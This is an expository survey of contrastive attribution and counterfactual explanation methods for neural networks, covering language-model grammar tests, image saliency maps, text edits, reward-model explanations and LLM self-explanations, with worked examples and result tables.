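*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between two outputs' logits among the input words. The output of each attention block is a sum with one term per position, and each term adds a definite amount to an output word's logit. Earlier layers mix other words into the vector at each position, so it soon stops representing only its own word. The paper's method, ALTI-Logit, estimates this mixture and divides each position's amount among the input words in proportion. In the paper's illustration, one position adds 10 to the logit of "time" and another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The contrastive version calculates this score for the fact and subtracts the score for the foil.

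The word scores do not account for the whole logit difference. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes one position at a time, and ALTI-Logit does not attribute these blocks' contributions to input words. Ferrando and colleagues find that the blocks help the model choose grammatical words.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, work on a text classifier's last layer. Let $h$ be the vector that the network has computed for the text and $w_P$ the weights for output $P$, so that $S_P = w_P \cdot h$. The fact beats the foil exactly when $u \cdot h > 0$, where $u = w_P - w_Q$. They project $h$ onto the direction $u$:

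$$C(h) = \frac{u u^\top}{u^\top u}\, h$$

This keeps the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ and discards the rest, which contributes equally to both logits. If we treat the toy classifier's two features as $h = (1, 1)$, then $u$ for "dog" rather than "cat" is $(0, 2)$ and the projection is $(0, 1)$, which no longer includes fur. Subtracting 4 times the fur feature from every logit changes both weight vectors but not $u$.

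To find out whether a phrase or a concept matters to the choice, they remove it, project the result, and measure

$$\delta = \frac{p_P}{p_P + p_Q} - \frac{q_P}{q_P + q_Q}$$

where $p$ stands for the probabilities before and $q$ for those after. A large positive $\delta$ means that the removal cost the fact much of its lead over this foil, whatever happened to the other outputs.

One can also hold the feature fixed and vary the foil to see which alternative the feature counts against. Jacovi and colleagues did this with a model that predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Such models are known to rely on word overlap, predicting entailment when every content word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Among the test pairs with this overlap, 64 per cent are really entailments, 30 per cent contradictions and 7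 per cent neutral. When the model had predicted entailment, removing the overlap concept gave a $\delta$ of 0.433 against "neutral" and only 0.006 against "contradiction". So overlap was a strong reason for the model to predict "entailment" rather than "neutral", but practically no reason to predict it rather than "contradiction". A plain score for overlap would not have shown this difference. The removal technique deletes only information that a linear function could read from $h$, so earlier layers may still have used the concept even when $\delta$ is small.

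### Agreement with grammar

Yin and Neubig tested their contrastive scores on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". The grammatical word served as the fact and the other as the foil. For eleven sets of pairs, covering five grammatical phenomena, they wrote rules to find the earlier word that determines which form is correct, here "teenagers". They then ranked the words of each sentence by attribution score and took the reciprocal of that word's rank, which is 1 if it comes first and ½ if it comes second. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters. Averaging their figures over the eleven sets gives the following mean reciprocal ranks.

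| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | | 0.57 | |

Contrast raises all six averages modestly, but the only clear success is contrastive erasure on GPT-Neo. Random scores do fairly well because the sentences are short, and several plain methods barely beat them. On GPT-Neo, contrastive gradient times input is no better than random and does worse than the plain version on eight of the eleven sets.

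The averages also hide large effects in both directions. Contrast helps most when the decisive word is far from the prediction. In sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb must agree with "sketch" rather than the nearer "lights", gradient times input on GPT-2 improves from 0.37 to 0.63. But when the decisive word comes just before the prediction, as in "this mouse" against "this mice", the plain version scores 0.98 and the contrastive one only 0.51. Plain gradient times input tends to credit the last word before the prediction whether or not it is decisive, so it scores well when that word happens to be the right one.

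An attribution that agrees with grammar may still be unfaithful, because the model may not rely on the word that grammar rules identify. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the eleven sets because many of their sentences resemble "Many people have", where the model could get the plural from "many" as easily as from "people". On the other nine sets and two further tests, they compared contrastive methods only. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version of it found the decisive word more reliably than the three methods of Yin and Neubig, and ALTI-Logit did particularly well over long distances. On one sentence where the choice between "has" and "have" depended on "report", the three older methods all missed "report" and disagreed with one another, so making a method contrastive does not fix its defects.

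An example in Yin and Neubig's paper shows how contrast can help. A system translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French must choose between the formal "votre" and the informal "ton". The plain explanation for "votre" highlights only English words, which cannot explain the choice because English "your" is neither formal nor informal. An explanation of why the system chose "votre" rather than "ton" gives prominence to the French words "Vous" and "pouvez", which the system has already written in the formal style.

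They also gave GPT-2 500 sentences for each of many common words, computed contrastive explanations against 10,000 foils, and grouped the foils with similar explanations. When the fact was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When it was "black", other colours formed one group and words such as "Asian" and "Italian" another. The word "relativity" mattered to the choice of "black" over another colour, presumably because of black holes. The groups suggest that GPT-2 uses similar context to rule out similar words, which a single plain attribution for "black" could not show.

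### Can people predict the model better?

Simulatability is how well somebody can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. Yin and Neubig measured it with ten graduate students in machine learning, who each saw 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs. For every sentence they chose which of two words GPT-2 had rated more likely. The pairs were easy to confuse, such as "son" and "brother", and GPT-2 was right in exactly half the cases, so nobody could score well by simply picking the correct word. A random draw decided whether students saw no explanation, one of two plain ones or one of two contrastive ones. (Whether a heat map can simply give away the answer in such a test is a separate worry.)

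| Explanation | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Students found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input, plain | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Contrast raised students' accuracy by about one and a half percentage points. The p-value was 0.050, right at the usual threshold, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs. Contrast had a larger effect on how often students called an explanation useful, and that effect was far less likely to be due to chance, but most of it came from erasure. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, students performed at about chance under every condition. The study supports a small advantage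 for contrast, but it tested an old model with ten participants who all knew the field.

### When there are few outputs

Eberle and colleagues examined text classification and found much less difference between contrastive and plain attributions. They trained nine models, three sizes each of RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, on four datasets and applied three attribution methods. On two datasets that labeled texts only as positive or negative, contrastive and plain LRP scores correlated above 0.99. They suggest that with two outputs, a plain attribution already takes account of the only alternative. For example, a two-output network may learn logits that are negatives of each other, in which case their difference is twice the original logit.

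With five medical professions or eight classes of animal, the rank correlation between contrastive and plain scores was 0.88 to 0.99 for RoBERTa, 0.70 to 0.86 for GPT-2, and 0.38 to 0.79 for T5. T5 writes its answer as text, so it chooses from a whole vocabulary, as a language model does. Eberle and colleagues conclude that contrast is more useful for generating text than for picking one of a few labels. For RoBERTa, the two kinds of explanation also differed more when the two leading classes had similar probabilities.

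They also tested the popular claim that contrastive explanations are closer to how people explain things. Crowd workers highlighted the words that justified a profession in 100 short biographies. One group answered "Why is this person described as a surgeon?" and the other answered a question such as "Why a surgeon rather than a physician?" The first group marked eight words on average and the second marked four. In one biography, only the first group marked "medical degree", which a surgeon and a physician would both have. Yet the groups agreed with each other about as well as people agreed within each group, and the models' contrastive scores matched the human highlights no better than the plain ones did. The largest gap in agreement was 0.06. The two groups had mostly chosen the same words, but the second group was stricter. This experiment tested plausibility, so it does not show which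 kind of score was more faithful to the models.

### Image classifiers since 2025

Later work on images pays more attention to which question a heat map is meant to answer. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and questions about a single breed from questions about a group, such as "Why dog?" A map that highlights fur texture may explain well why a model chose husky over shih-tzu but poorly why it chose dog over cat. Standard tests delete the highlighted pixels and track the score of one class, so they cannot detect the difference. Elisha and colleagues instead track the gap between the two classes' probabilities as the pixels are deleted.

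They compared ten methods on four networks and three image collections. The best method, which combines attributions from several layers, scored about 25 on questions about two sibling classes and about 36 on questions about two groups, such as cars and trucks. They infer that it is harder to explain a choice between similar classes, which share most of their visual features. That is likely, but the two scores come from different formulas, so the gap between them is weak evidence. The study also does not test whether a contrastive map beats the plain map from the same method.

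Li, Zhao and colleagues' *DiffCAM* replaces the foil's logit with real examples. It takes a group of reference images, such as pictures of the foil class, and finds the direction in the network's internal features that best separates the image being explained from the group. The paper gives the example of a student who fails a language test. Across all students, writing matters more to the result than reading, so a method based on the classifier's sensitivity attributes the failure to writing. But this student writes as well as the average student who passes and reads much worse, so reading is the better explanation. Comparing an image with real examples is closer to Lipton's comparison of two actual cases than a logit difference is.

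On ImageNet, DiffCAM's maps overlapped with the objects in the pictures about as well as those of the best existing method, and it scored comparably on a test of faithfulness. DiffCAM does not use the classifier's prediction, so it can be applied to networks that do not classify. For the same reason, its maps show how the network's representation of an image differs from those of the images it is compared with, and a further test is needed to show that the difference affected the answer. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) also contrasts internal activations, in text classifiers, and scores better on removal tests than competing methods, including on Llama-2.

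### Evidence that both outputs share

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me!*, object that features shared by several classes "would be lost with contrast alone". In the toy classifier, for example, fur gets a score of 0 for "dog" rather than "cat", but deleting it lowers the probability of "dog" from 88 to 79 per cent. Someone who saw only that contrast could conclude that the classifier ignores fur.

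The score of 0 is still correct for the question of why the model favors "dog" over "cat". With or without fur, the model gives "dog" 7.4 times the probability of "cat". When the fur is removed, most of the probability that "dog" loses goes to "car", and fur scores 3 in the contrast with "car". Jacovi and colleagues argue more generally that anything that supports both outputs equally has no bearing on the choice between them.

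The lost evidence is also hard to quantify. In the original classifier, fur adds 3 to both "dog" and "cat", and after the shift it subtracts 1 from both, though the predictions are identical. Only a comparison with a third output can show that fur is evidence for the two animals. So shared evidence is also contrastive, because it favours a pair or group of outputs over the rest.

VAR, proposed by Walter and colleagues, computes a plain attribution map for each class in a chosen set, then uses softmax at each pixel to turn the classes' scores into shares. A pixel stays in a class's map if that class's share is noticeably above an equal split. Two similar classes can therefore both keep a feature that the other classes in the set lack. However, the final map multiplies the share by the plain score, so adding the same function to every logit can still change the map.

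VAR placed attributions more accurately but did not bring a comparable gain in faithfulness, as measured by insertion tests. To test placement, Walter and colleagues put four ImageNet pictures in a grid and measured how much of each class's attribution fell in the correct quarter. With the network ResNet-50, VAR raised this by 0.24 on average over five methods, and for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, it rose from 0.35 to 0.89. On ordinary photographs the average gain was 0.04. The insertion tests restore the highest-ranked pixels first and track the network's confidence. With VAR, Grad-CAM's score on these tests rose from 0.73 to 0.74 on ResNet-50 and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 on a vision transformer.

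Contrasts with single foils can also recover the shared evidence, because the scores from one contrast can be subtracted from those of another. For gradient times input, subtracting the scores for "dog" rather than "cat" from those for "dog" rather than "car" gives 3 for fur and 0 for snout, the attribution for "cat" rather than "car". Two contrasts thus contain all the information the method can provide about three outputs. Covering a classifier with a thousand outputs takes 999 contrasts, and covering a language model takes tens of thousands for every word it writes, so in practice people look at very few.

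## How do counterfactual explanations answer by changing the input?

A counterfactual explanation describes a slightly different input that would have produced the foil, whereas a contrastive attribution keeps the input fixed and divides a difference in scores among its features. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations of automated decisions for the people they affect. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant learns nothing about the inside of the model, but can check that the bank recorded the right income, contest the decision, or try to earn more.

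A counterfactual is easier to check than a heat map, because anyone with access to the model can run the model on the edited input. Researchers call a counterfactual valid if the output changes, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed the output.

### The nearest input that gives the foil

Training a network holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output $f(x')$ matches a chosen value $y'$:

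$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term measures how far the output is from the chosen value, and $d$ measures how far the new input $x'$ is from the original $x$. A computer solves for $x'$ with a given $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough. For the distance they suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

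where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person is from the median on feature $k$. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute changes, rather than their squares, tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt, in thousands of pounds, and has two outputs:

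$$S_{\text{approve}} = 0.1\,\text{income} - 0.15\,\text{debt} - 3, \qquad S_{\text{refuse}} = 0$$

An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 gets an "approve" logit of −1.5, so the model refuses with a probability of 82 per cent. Suppose also that the median absolute deviation is £15,000 for income and £10,000 for debt. Each change in the table raises the logit to 0, which puts the applicant exactly on the borderline.

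| Change | Distance in pounds | Distance weighted by MAD | Sum of squared weighted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn £15,000 more | 15,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Owe £10,000 less | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Earn £7,500 more and owe £5,000 less | 12,500 | 1 | 0.5 |

Measured in pounds, the nearest counterfactual is clearing the debt. With the MAD weights, all three changes are equally near, and so is every other mixture of the two. Squaring the weighted changes favours the even mixture. The model is the same in each case, so the choice of distance alone determines which explanation the applicant receives. Lipton objected that "why P rather than not P?" leaves open how P would have failed. Naming a foil does not settle that here, because the applicant could have become creditworthy in many ways.

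Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. They run their search from several random starting points. When the model is complicated, the runs often end at different counterfactuals, and these can be given to the person. They also say that the smallest change to the input may not be the most helpful one if the person cannot make it.

### Scoring the actual input or editing it

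"Why did the model refuse rather than approve?" and "What would have made the model approve?" are similar questions, but they only sometimes have the same answer. For example, Miller's classifier labelled a creature "bee" rather than "fly" because it had a stinger and four wings. Removing the stinger and two of the wings changes the output to "fly".

Feature attribution and the counterfactual give different answers in the loan example. Gradient times input, applied to the "refuse" logit minus the "approve" logit, gives −3 for income and 1.5 for debt. Income counts against refusal because £30,000 is better than no income, yet the bank's explanation gives income as the reason for refusal. Both answers are correct, but the attribution compares the applicant with somebody who has no income and no debts, while the counterfactual compares them with somebody who only just qualifies.

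We can use a counterfactual as the baseline for integrated gradients. With a baseline of £45,000 in income and £10,000 in debt, income gets a score of 1.5 and debt gets 0. With a baseline of £30,000 in income and no debt, the scores are reversed. Either way they add up to 1.5, the whole gap between the logits, because both baselines are on the borderline, where the gap is zero.

When a model has more than two outputs, a contrastive attribution still concerns only the fact and the foil, but a counterfactual must put the foil ahead of every other output. An edit that makes "whippet" more probable than "greyhound" is not enough if a third breed then comes first. Adding the same function to every logit leaves a counterfactual unchanged, because a counterfactual depends only on the model's predictions.

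### Near but impossible

Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the student's original data.

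The counterfactuals still depended heavily on the distance function. For one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a counterfactual with a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. The MAD-weighted distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, so a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the model ignores it.

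Counterfactual explanations are harder to produce for images. Attacks on image classifiers search for the smallest change that alters the output. The result is formally a counterfactual, but the change is usually a faint pattern spread over many pixels that people can barely see, and the altered pictures seem to fall just outside the range of real images. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original input, and that researchers needed a better description of real images before they could rely on counterfactuals for them.

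Another way to avoid impossible inputs is to use real ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes its counterfactuals from an existing table, using rows that differ from the original in only a few features. It criticises earlier tests for inserting random words or letting a language model edit freely, which often produced irrelevant or unnatural text. Real rows avoid this problem, but the nearest one may be some way from the point where the output changes.

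### Explaining by what is absent

A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The symptoms present fit both illnesses, so the absent ones decide the matter. Doctors call these absent symptoms pertinent negatives, and Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for the equivalent in a neural network's input. For an image $x_0$ with output $P$, their method searches for something to add to the blank background, $\delta$, by minimising

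$$c \cdot \max\{S_P(x_0 + \delta) - \max_{Q \neq P} S_Q(x_0 + \delta),\, -\kappa\} + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert x_0 + \delta - AE(x_0 + \delta) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls as the strongest rival overtakes $P$, and stops falling once the rival leads by $\kappa$. The next two keep the addition small and confine it to few pixels. $AE$ is an autoencoder, a network trained here to compress and reconstruct real pictures. It reconstructs strange ones badly, so the last term penalises unrealistic additions. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the terms' relative weights.

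A second search finds the pertinent positive, a small part of the existing image that the network still labels $P$ when everything else is blank. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive is a set of pixels that looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. Gradient times input could not pick out that line, because background pixels have a value of zero and so score zero whatever their gradient.

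The search in this method picks whichever rival class is easiest to reach as the foil, so a user who wanted to know why a digit is not an 8 may instead learn why it is a 3 rather than a 5. Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied the method to invoice fraud detection and brain scans, both without an autoencoder. They had too few scans to train one, and they didn't need one for invoices because nearly any combination of values was plausible.

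### Minimal edits of text

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, let the user choose the foil. In one example, a classifier is given a letter promising to meet Ann "at the train station" and predicts that Ann will travel by train. To explain why it did not predict "on foot", MiCE changes the letter to say that the writer will meet Ann at her home on foot. If the foil were "by car", the edit would be different.

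MiCE first trains an editor, a copy of the language model T5, to fill gaps in a text when given the label the text should have. The gaps replace the words with the largest gradient norms, so MiCE uses a feature attribution to decide where to edit. To explain a text, it then removes some of the words with the largest gradient norms, puts the foil in front as the label, and has the editor generate 15 candidate versions. A binary search adjusts the share of words removed, up to 55 per cent, to find the smallest share that changes the prediction to the foil. If no version has changed the prediction, the three with the highest probability of the foil go into another round, for up to three rounds.

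Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on classifiers for film reviews, newsgroup topics and multiple-choice reading questions. The foil was always the second most probable output.

| Task | Foil reached | Words changed | Foil reached, random gaps | Words changed, random gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17% | 100% | 26% |
| Newsgroups | 99% | 26% | 97% | 38% |
| Reading questions | 92% | 33% | 80% | 44% |

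Choosing which words to blank out by gradient score produced smaller edits than choosing them at random, which is some evidence that the classifiers relied on the words with high scores. The edited texts were about as natural as the originals, as measured by a separate language model. But an edit that rewrites a third of a passage does not isolate a reason very well, and a smaller edit may exist, since MiCE tries only a sample of the possible ones.

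### When there is no class to change

A language model's reply is not one of a fixed list of labels, so it is unclear what a "different" output would be. Even a trivial rewording is a different sequence of tokens. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, have the user supply a function $g$ that scores how the new reply differs from the old one. The explanation is the prompt closest to the original whose reply scores at least a threshold $\delta$:

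$$\min_x f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_0, \text{LLM}(x_0), \text{LLM}(x)) \geq \delta$$

Here $\text{LLM}(x)$ is the reply to prompt $x$, and $f$ counts the replacements in the prompt. One choice of $g$ is the probability, estimated by a textual inference model, that the new reply contradicts the old one, minus the probability that the old reply contradicts itself, which should be near zero. Another is how much less helpful the new reply is, as estimated by a model of human preferences. For summaries, $g$ is higher when the prompt stays similar while the reply changes. In one example, Llama 3.1 answered a question about right-wing conservatism by calling political trends complex, and gave the opposite answer when the question mentioned only conservatism.

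The simpler version, m-CELL, splits the prompt into pieces of one to three words. It blanks out each piece in turn, has T5 fill the gap, sends the new prompt to the language model and scores the reply. If no reply passes the threshold, it keeps the highest-scoring change and repeats with the remaining pieces. This takes too many calls to the model for a long document, so the full CELL method limits the number of calls. It divides them between new changes to the original prompt and further changes to earlier versions, and gradually concentrates on the best candidates.

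On 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL found a less helpful reply for 88 to 95 per cent and a contradictory one for 58 to 79 per cent, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with asking a language model to edit the prompt to produce a contradiction. CELL's edits led to contradictions 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for the language model's edits. The comparison favours CELL, because an inference classifier labelled the contradictions and CELL searches for replies that score highly with such a model.

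The formula also treats the reply as a fixed function of the prompt. A system that samples its tokens at random may answer the same prompt differently twice, so a change in the reply may not be due to the edit.

### Explaining reward models

Developers train language models using reward models, which score replies by how much people would like them. A single score means little, but comparing two replies has two possible outcomes, so one can ask what would have reversed the result. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to make the winning reply worse, or the losing reply better, along 15 attributes such as harmlessness and length. Edits that reverse the preference are counterfactuals, and the rest are semifactuals, which show that the preference would have been the same despite the change.

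The method found counterfactuals for both replies in 69 and 80 per cent of comparisons on two datasets of short replies, and in 33 per cent on a third with long replies. Two simpler methods never exceeded 26 per cent. Jiang and colleagues note that a counterfactual is not guaranteed for any given comparison. Of the three reward models, only one had trained on data about harmful replies. Consistent with its training, making the winning reply more harmful reversed that model's preferences most often. The edits also exposed a flaw in this model. In a conversation about betting on dog fights, adding disrespectful language to the better reply raised its score.

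He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, replace the fixed list of attributes with a language model trained to describe what a reward model prefers. To check a description, they add the described behaviour to the lower-scoring reply, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring reply, which should lower its score. On 300 new pairs of replies scored by one reward model, 48 per cent of the best explainer's descriptions passed both checks, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-4o and 21 per cent for descriptions from Jiang and colleagues' list. Some advantage was to be expected, because the explainer learned from descriptions that had passed the same kind of check.

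The descriptions still helped him and his colleagues identify superficial habits that the reward models favoured, such as padding and polished phrasing. They then retrained the models on examples where the worse reply had the habit. One model's accuracy on a test of such habits rose from 70 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

### Can a model say what would change its own answer?

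Asking a language model for a counterfactual would take much less computation than searching for one. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) notes that asking needs no gradients or optimisation. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how good the answers are, using tasks small enough to list every possible input. In one, a model used a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, which gave 1,920 cases. The others concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers recorded each model's prediction for every case, so they knew the nearest input that would change any given answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and ran the model on that counterfactual in a new conversation, where it could not see its earlier answer.

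Seven models asked simply for a counterfactual nearly always gave a valid one, but the change was usually much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid counterfactual every time, but its edits overshot the nearest valid one by 16, 42 and 50 per cent of the span of the data on the three tasks. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46 per cent of cases, which is a valid answer but shows almost nothing about where the model's prediction changes.

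When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made edits that were too small. On the income task, average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The models found an exact nearest counterfactual in 15 per cent of cases on average, up from 3 per cent, and no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Rewording the request 20 times made little difference. The reasoning models could pick the closest of four inputs 98 to 100 per cent of the time, so they understood the distance measure. One model's predictions varied near the borderline, but 91 per cent of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the task. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer and instead referred to an outside model. Telling it to predict its own answer raised validity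 only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their models were all fairly large, and their counterfactuals were nearly always valid when big edits were allowed. Kalyvas and colleagues found that the edits stayed close to the original text, but they could not detect overshooting because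 they did not know the nearest edit that would have worked.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had models name the important words before editing them. The edits became smaller and matched people's choices better, but they changed the model's answer less often. Naming the words first therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

Training can help models write somewhat better counterfactuals. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models with 4 to 12 billion parameters write many counterfactuals in seven languages, scored each one for changing the answer and staying close to the original, then trained the models to prefer the high scorers. Validity rose by an average of 12.55 per cent relative to ordinary prompting, and the edits stayed slightly closer to the original. Gemma 3 4B's validity on topic classification, for example, rose from 62 to 68 per cent. About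 a third of its counterfactuals were still invalid, so a user would have to run the model on each one before relying on it.

### Changing the model's answer without changing the world

Wachter and colleagues compare a counterfactual about a model to one about a person's beliefs. Someone who trusts you because you are a Capricorn would trust you less if you had been born in June. This counterfactual correctly explains their trust, but your birthday has no effect on how trustworthy you are. Likewise, the paper's network for predicting diabetes would have given one woman a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. This does not show that a drug that brought her insulin to that level would change her chance of developing diabetes.

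Their method also changes each feature as if it were independent of the others. Someone who changes career to earn £15,000 more may also have spent less time in their current job, and a model that uses both facts might still refuse the loan. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering income and career changes together, but do not think lenders should have to build a causal model of their customers' lives. They point out that assuming independence is sensible when someone is checking their records for errors, because a clerk who mistypes an income does not change anything else on the form.

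A counterfactual that changes the output may still be poor advice on what to do next. In medicine, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that an explanation may have no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive edit. A borrower who acts on a counterfactual can also be refused again if the lender has since replaced the model.

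## Who picks the alternative, and with what knowledge of the answer?

Contrastive attributions and counterfactual explanations both need a foil, which researchers choose in five main ways. Each way requires somebody to know something beforehand.

| Foil | What the chooser has to know |
|---|---|
| The runner-up (the output with the second-highest score) | The model's scores |
| The average of all the other outputs | The model's scores |
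| The output the user expected | What the user had in mind |
| The correct output | The right answer |
| The other half of a minimal pair | Two nearly identical examples, and which one is correct |

A program can find the runner-up or average the other outputs on its own, but the average is a weak foil. In the toy classifier, contrasting "dog" with the average of "cat" and "car" gives 1.5 for fur and 2 for snout. The "car" output counts as much as "cat", although the model gives it a probability below 1 per cent. The more outputs there are, the less each likely alternative counts. Eriksson and colleagues used this foil with their network for 200 species of bird, where each other species has a weight of 1/199, and the heat maps looked almost the same as the plain ones. Contrasting each of the two leading species with the other gave maps that were exact opposites, as the subtraction guarantees.

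A foil taken from the model's own scores can reveal a fault even if nobody supplies the right answer. For one bird picture, the weighted contrast for the top-scoring species highlighted a few spots of background, which suggests that the network was relying on something other than the bird.

Minimal pairs, such as the BLiMP sentences that Yin and Neubig used, require much more knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, to rank training examples by their influence on a correct sentence compared with its incorrect partner. Outside a test set, nobody provides the partner or marks the correct sentence, so the paper also tests ranking by the correct sentence alone. This was not enough for reflexive pronouns or for words such as "ever", which need a negative context.

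### Guessing what the questioner expected

The model's runner-up may not be the alternative that a person has in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) make this objection to foils chosen by closeness in the model in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their exercise recommendation system uses a second model to predict what an average person would choose, and explains only the points on which the AI's choice differs from that prediction. In an online experiment, 628 people worked with no AI, with ordinary explanations, or with contrastive explanations whose foil was the predicted choice, a random choice or the person's own first answer.

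People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more about the task than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate. They also learned more than people who saw random foils, but that difference was only marginally significant. Asking people for their own answer first gave no significant advantage in learning or accuracy over predicting it, and it left them feeling less competent and less in control. The experiment measured only short-term learning and did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the AI.

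People usually have to guess the foil when somebody asks them a why-question. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* concludes that they are good at it, and suggests that they may look for an alternative whose history resembles that of the fact. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested this idea against two others in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*. They wrote 15 short vignettes, three versions of each of five scenarios, and divided 200 people into four groups. The first group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose what the questioner meant from three options. The other groups chose from the three corresponding events. The second group chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The third chose the event closest to what happened, and the fourth chose what could have happened instead.

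The last judgement, which Besch and Gerstenberg call hindsight expectation, predicted the foils best. It accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in how often people chose each foil, compared with 37 per cent for closeness and 33 per cent for prior expectation. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before learning the outcome, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once they know that Sally opened the window, they would naturally ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

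So even in ordinary conversation, people work out the foil after they know the outcome. The result is a little weaker than it looks from the numbers, because "What could have happened instead?" is nearly a request for a foil. Besch and Gerstenberg also supplied all the options, so the experiment does not show which foils people would think of on their own.

They gave the same vignettes to four language models, sampling each answer 50 times.

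| | Variation explained by prior expectation | By closeness | By hindsight expectation | Vignettes where the favourite foil matched people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 37% | 67% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 6% | 37% | 10 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 4% | 31% | 12 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 7% | 21% | 16% | 6 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 8% | 3% | 5 of 15 |

Random guessing among three options would match people's favourite on about 5 of the 15 vignettes, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. The larger models often chose the same foils as people, but those foils were only weakly related to the models' own answers about what could have happened. When a second analysis tried to predict individual choices, none of the three judgements beat random guessing for any of the models, whereas hindsight expectation easily beat it for people. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude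 that users of chatbots may need to state the foil explicitly.

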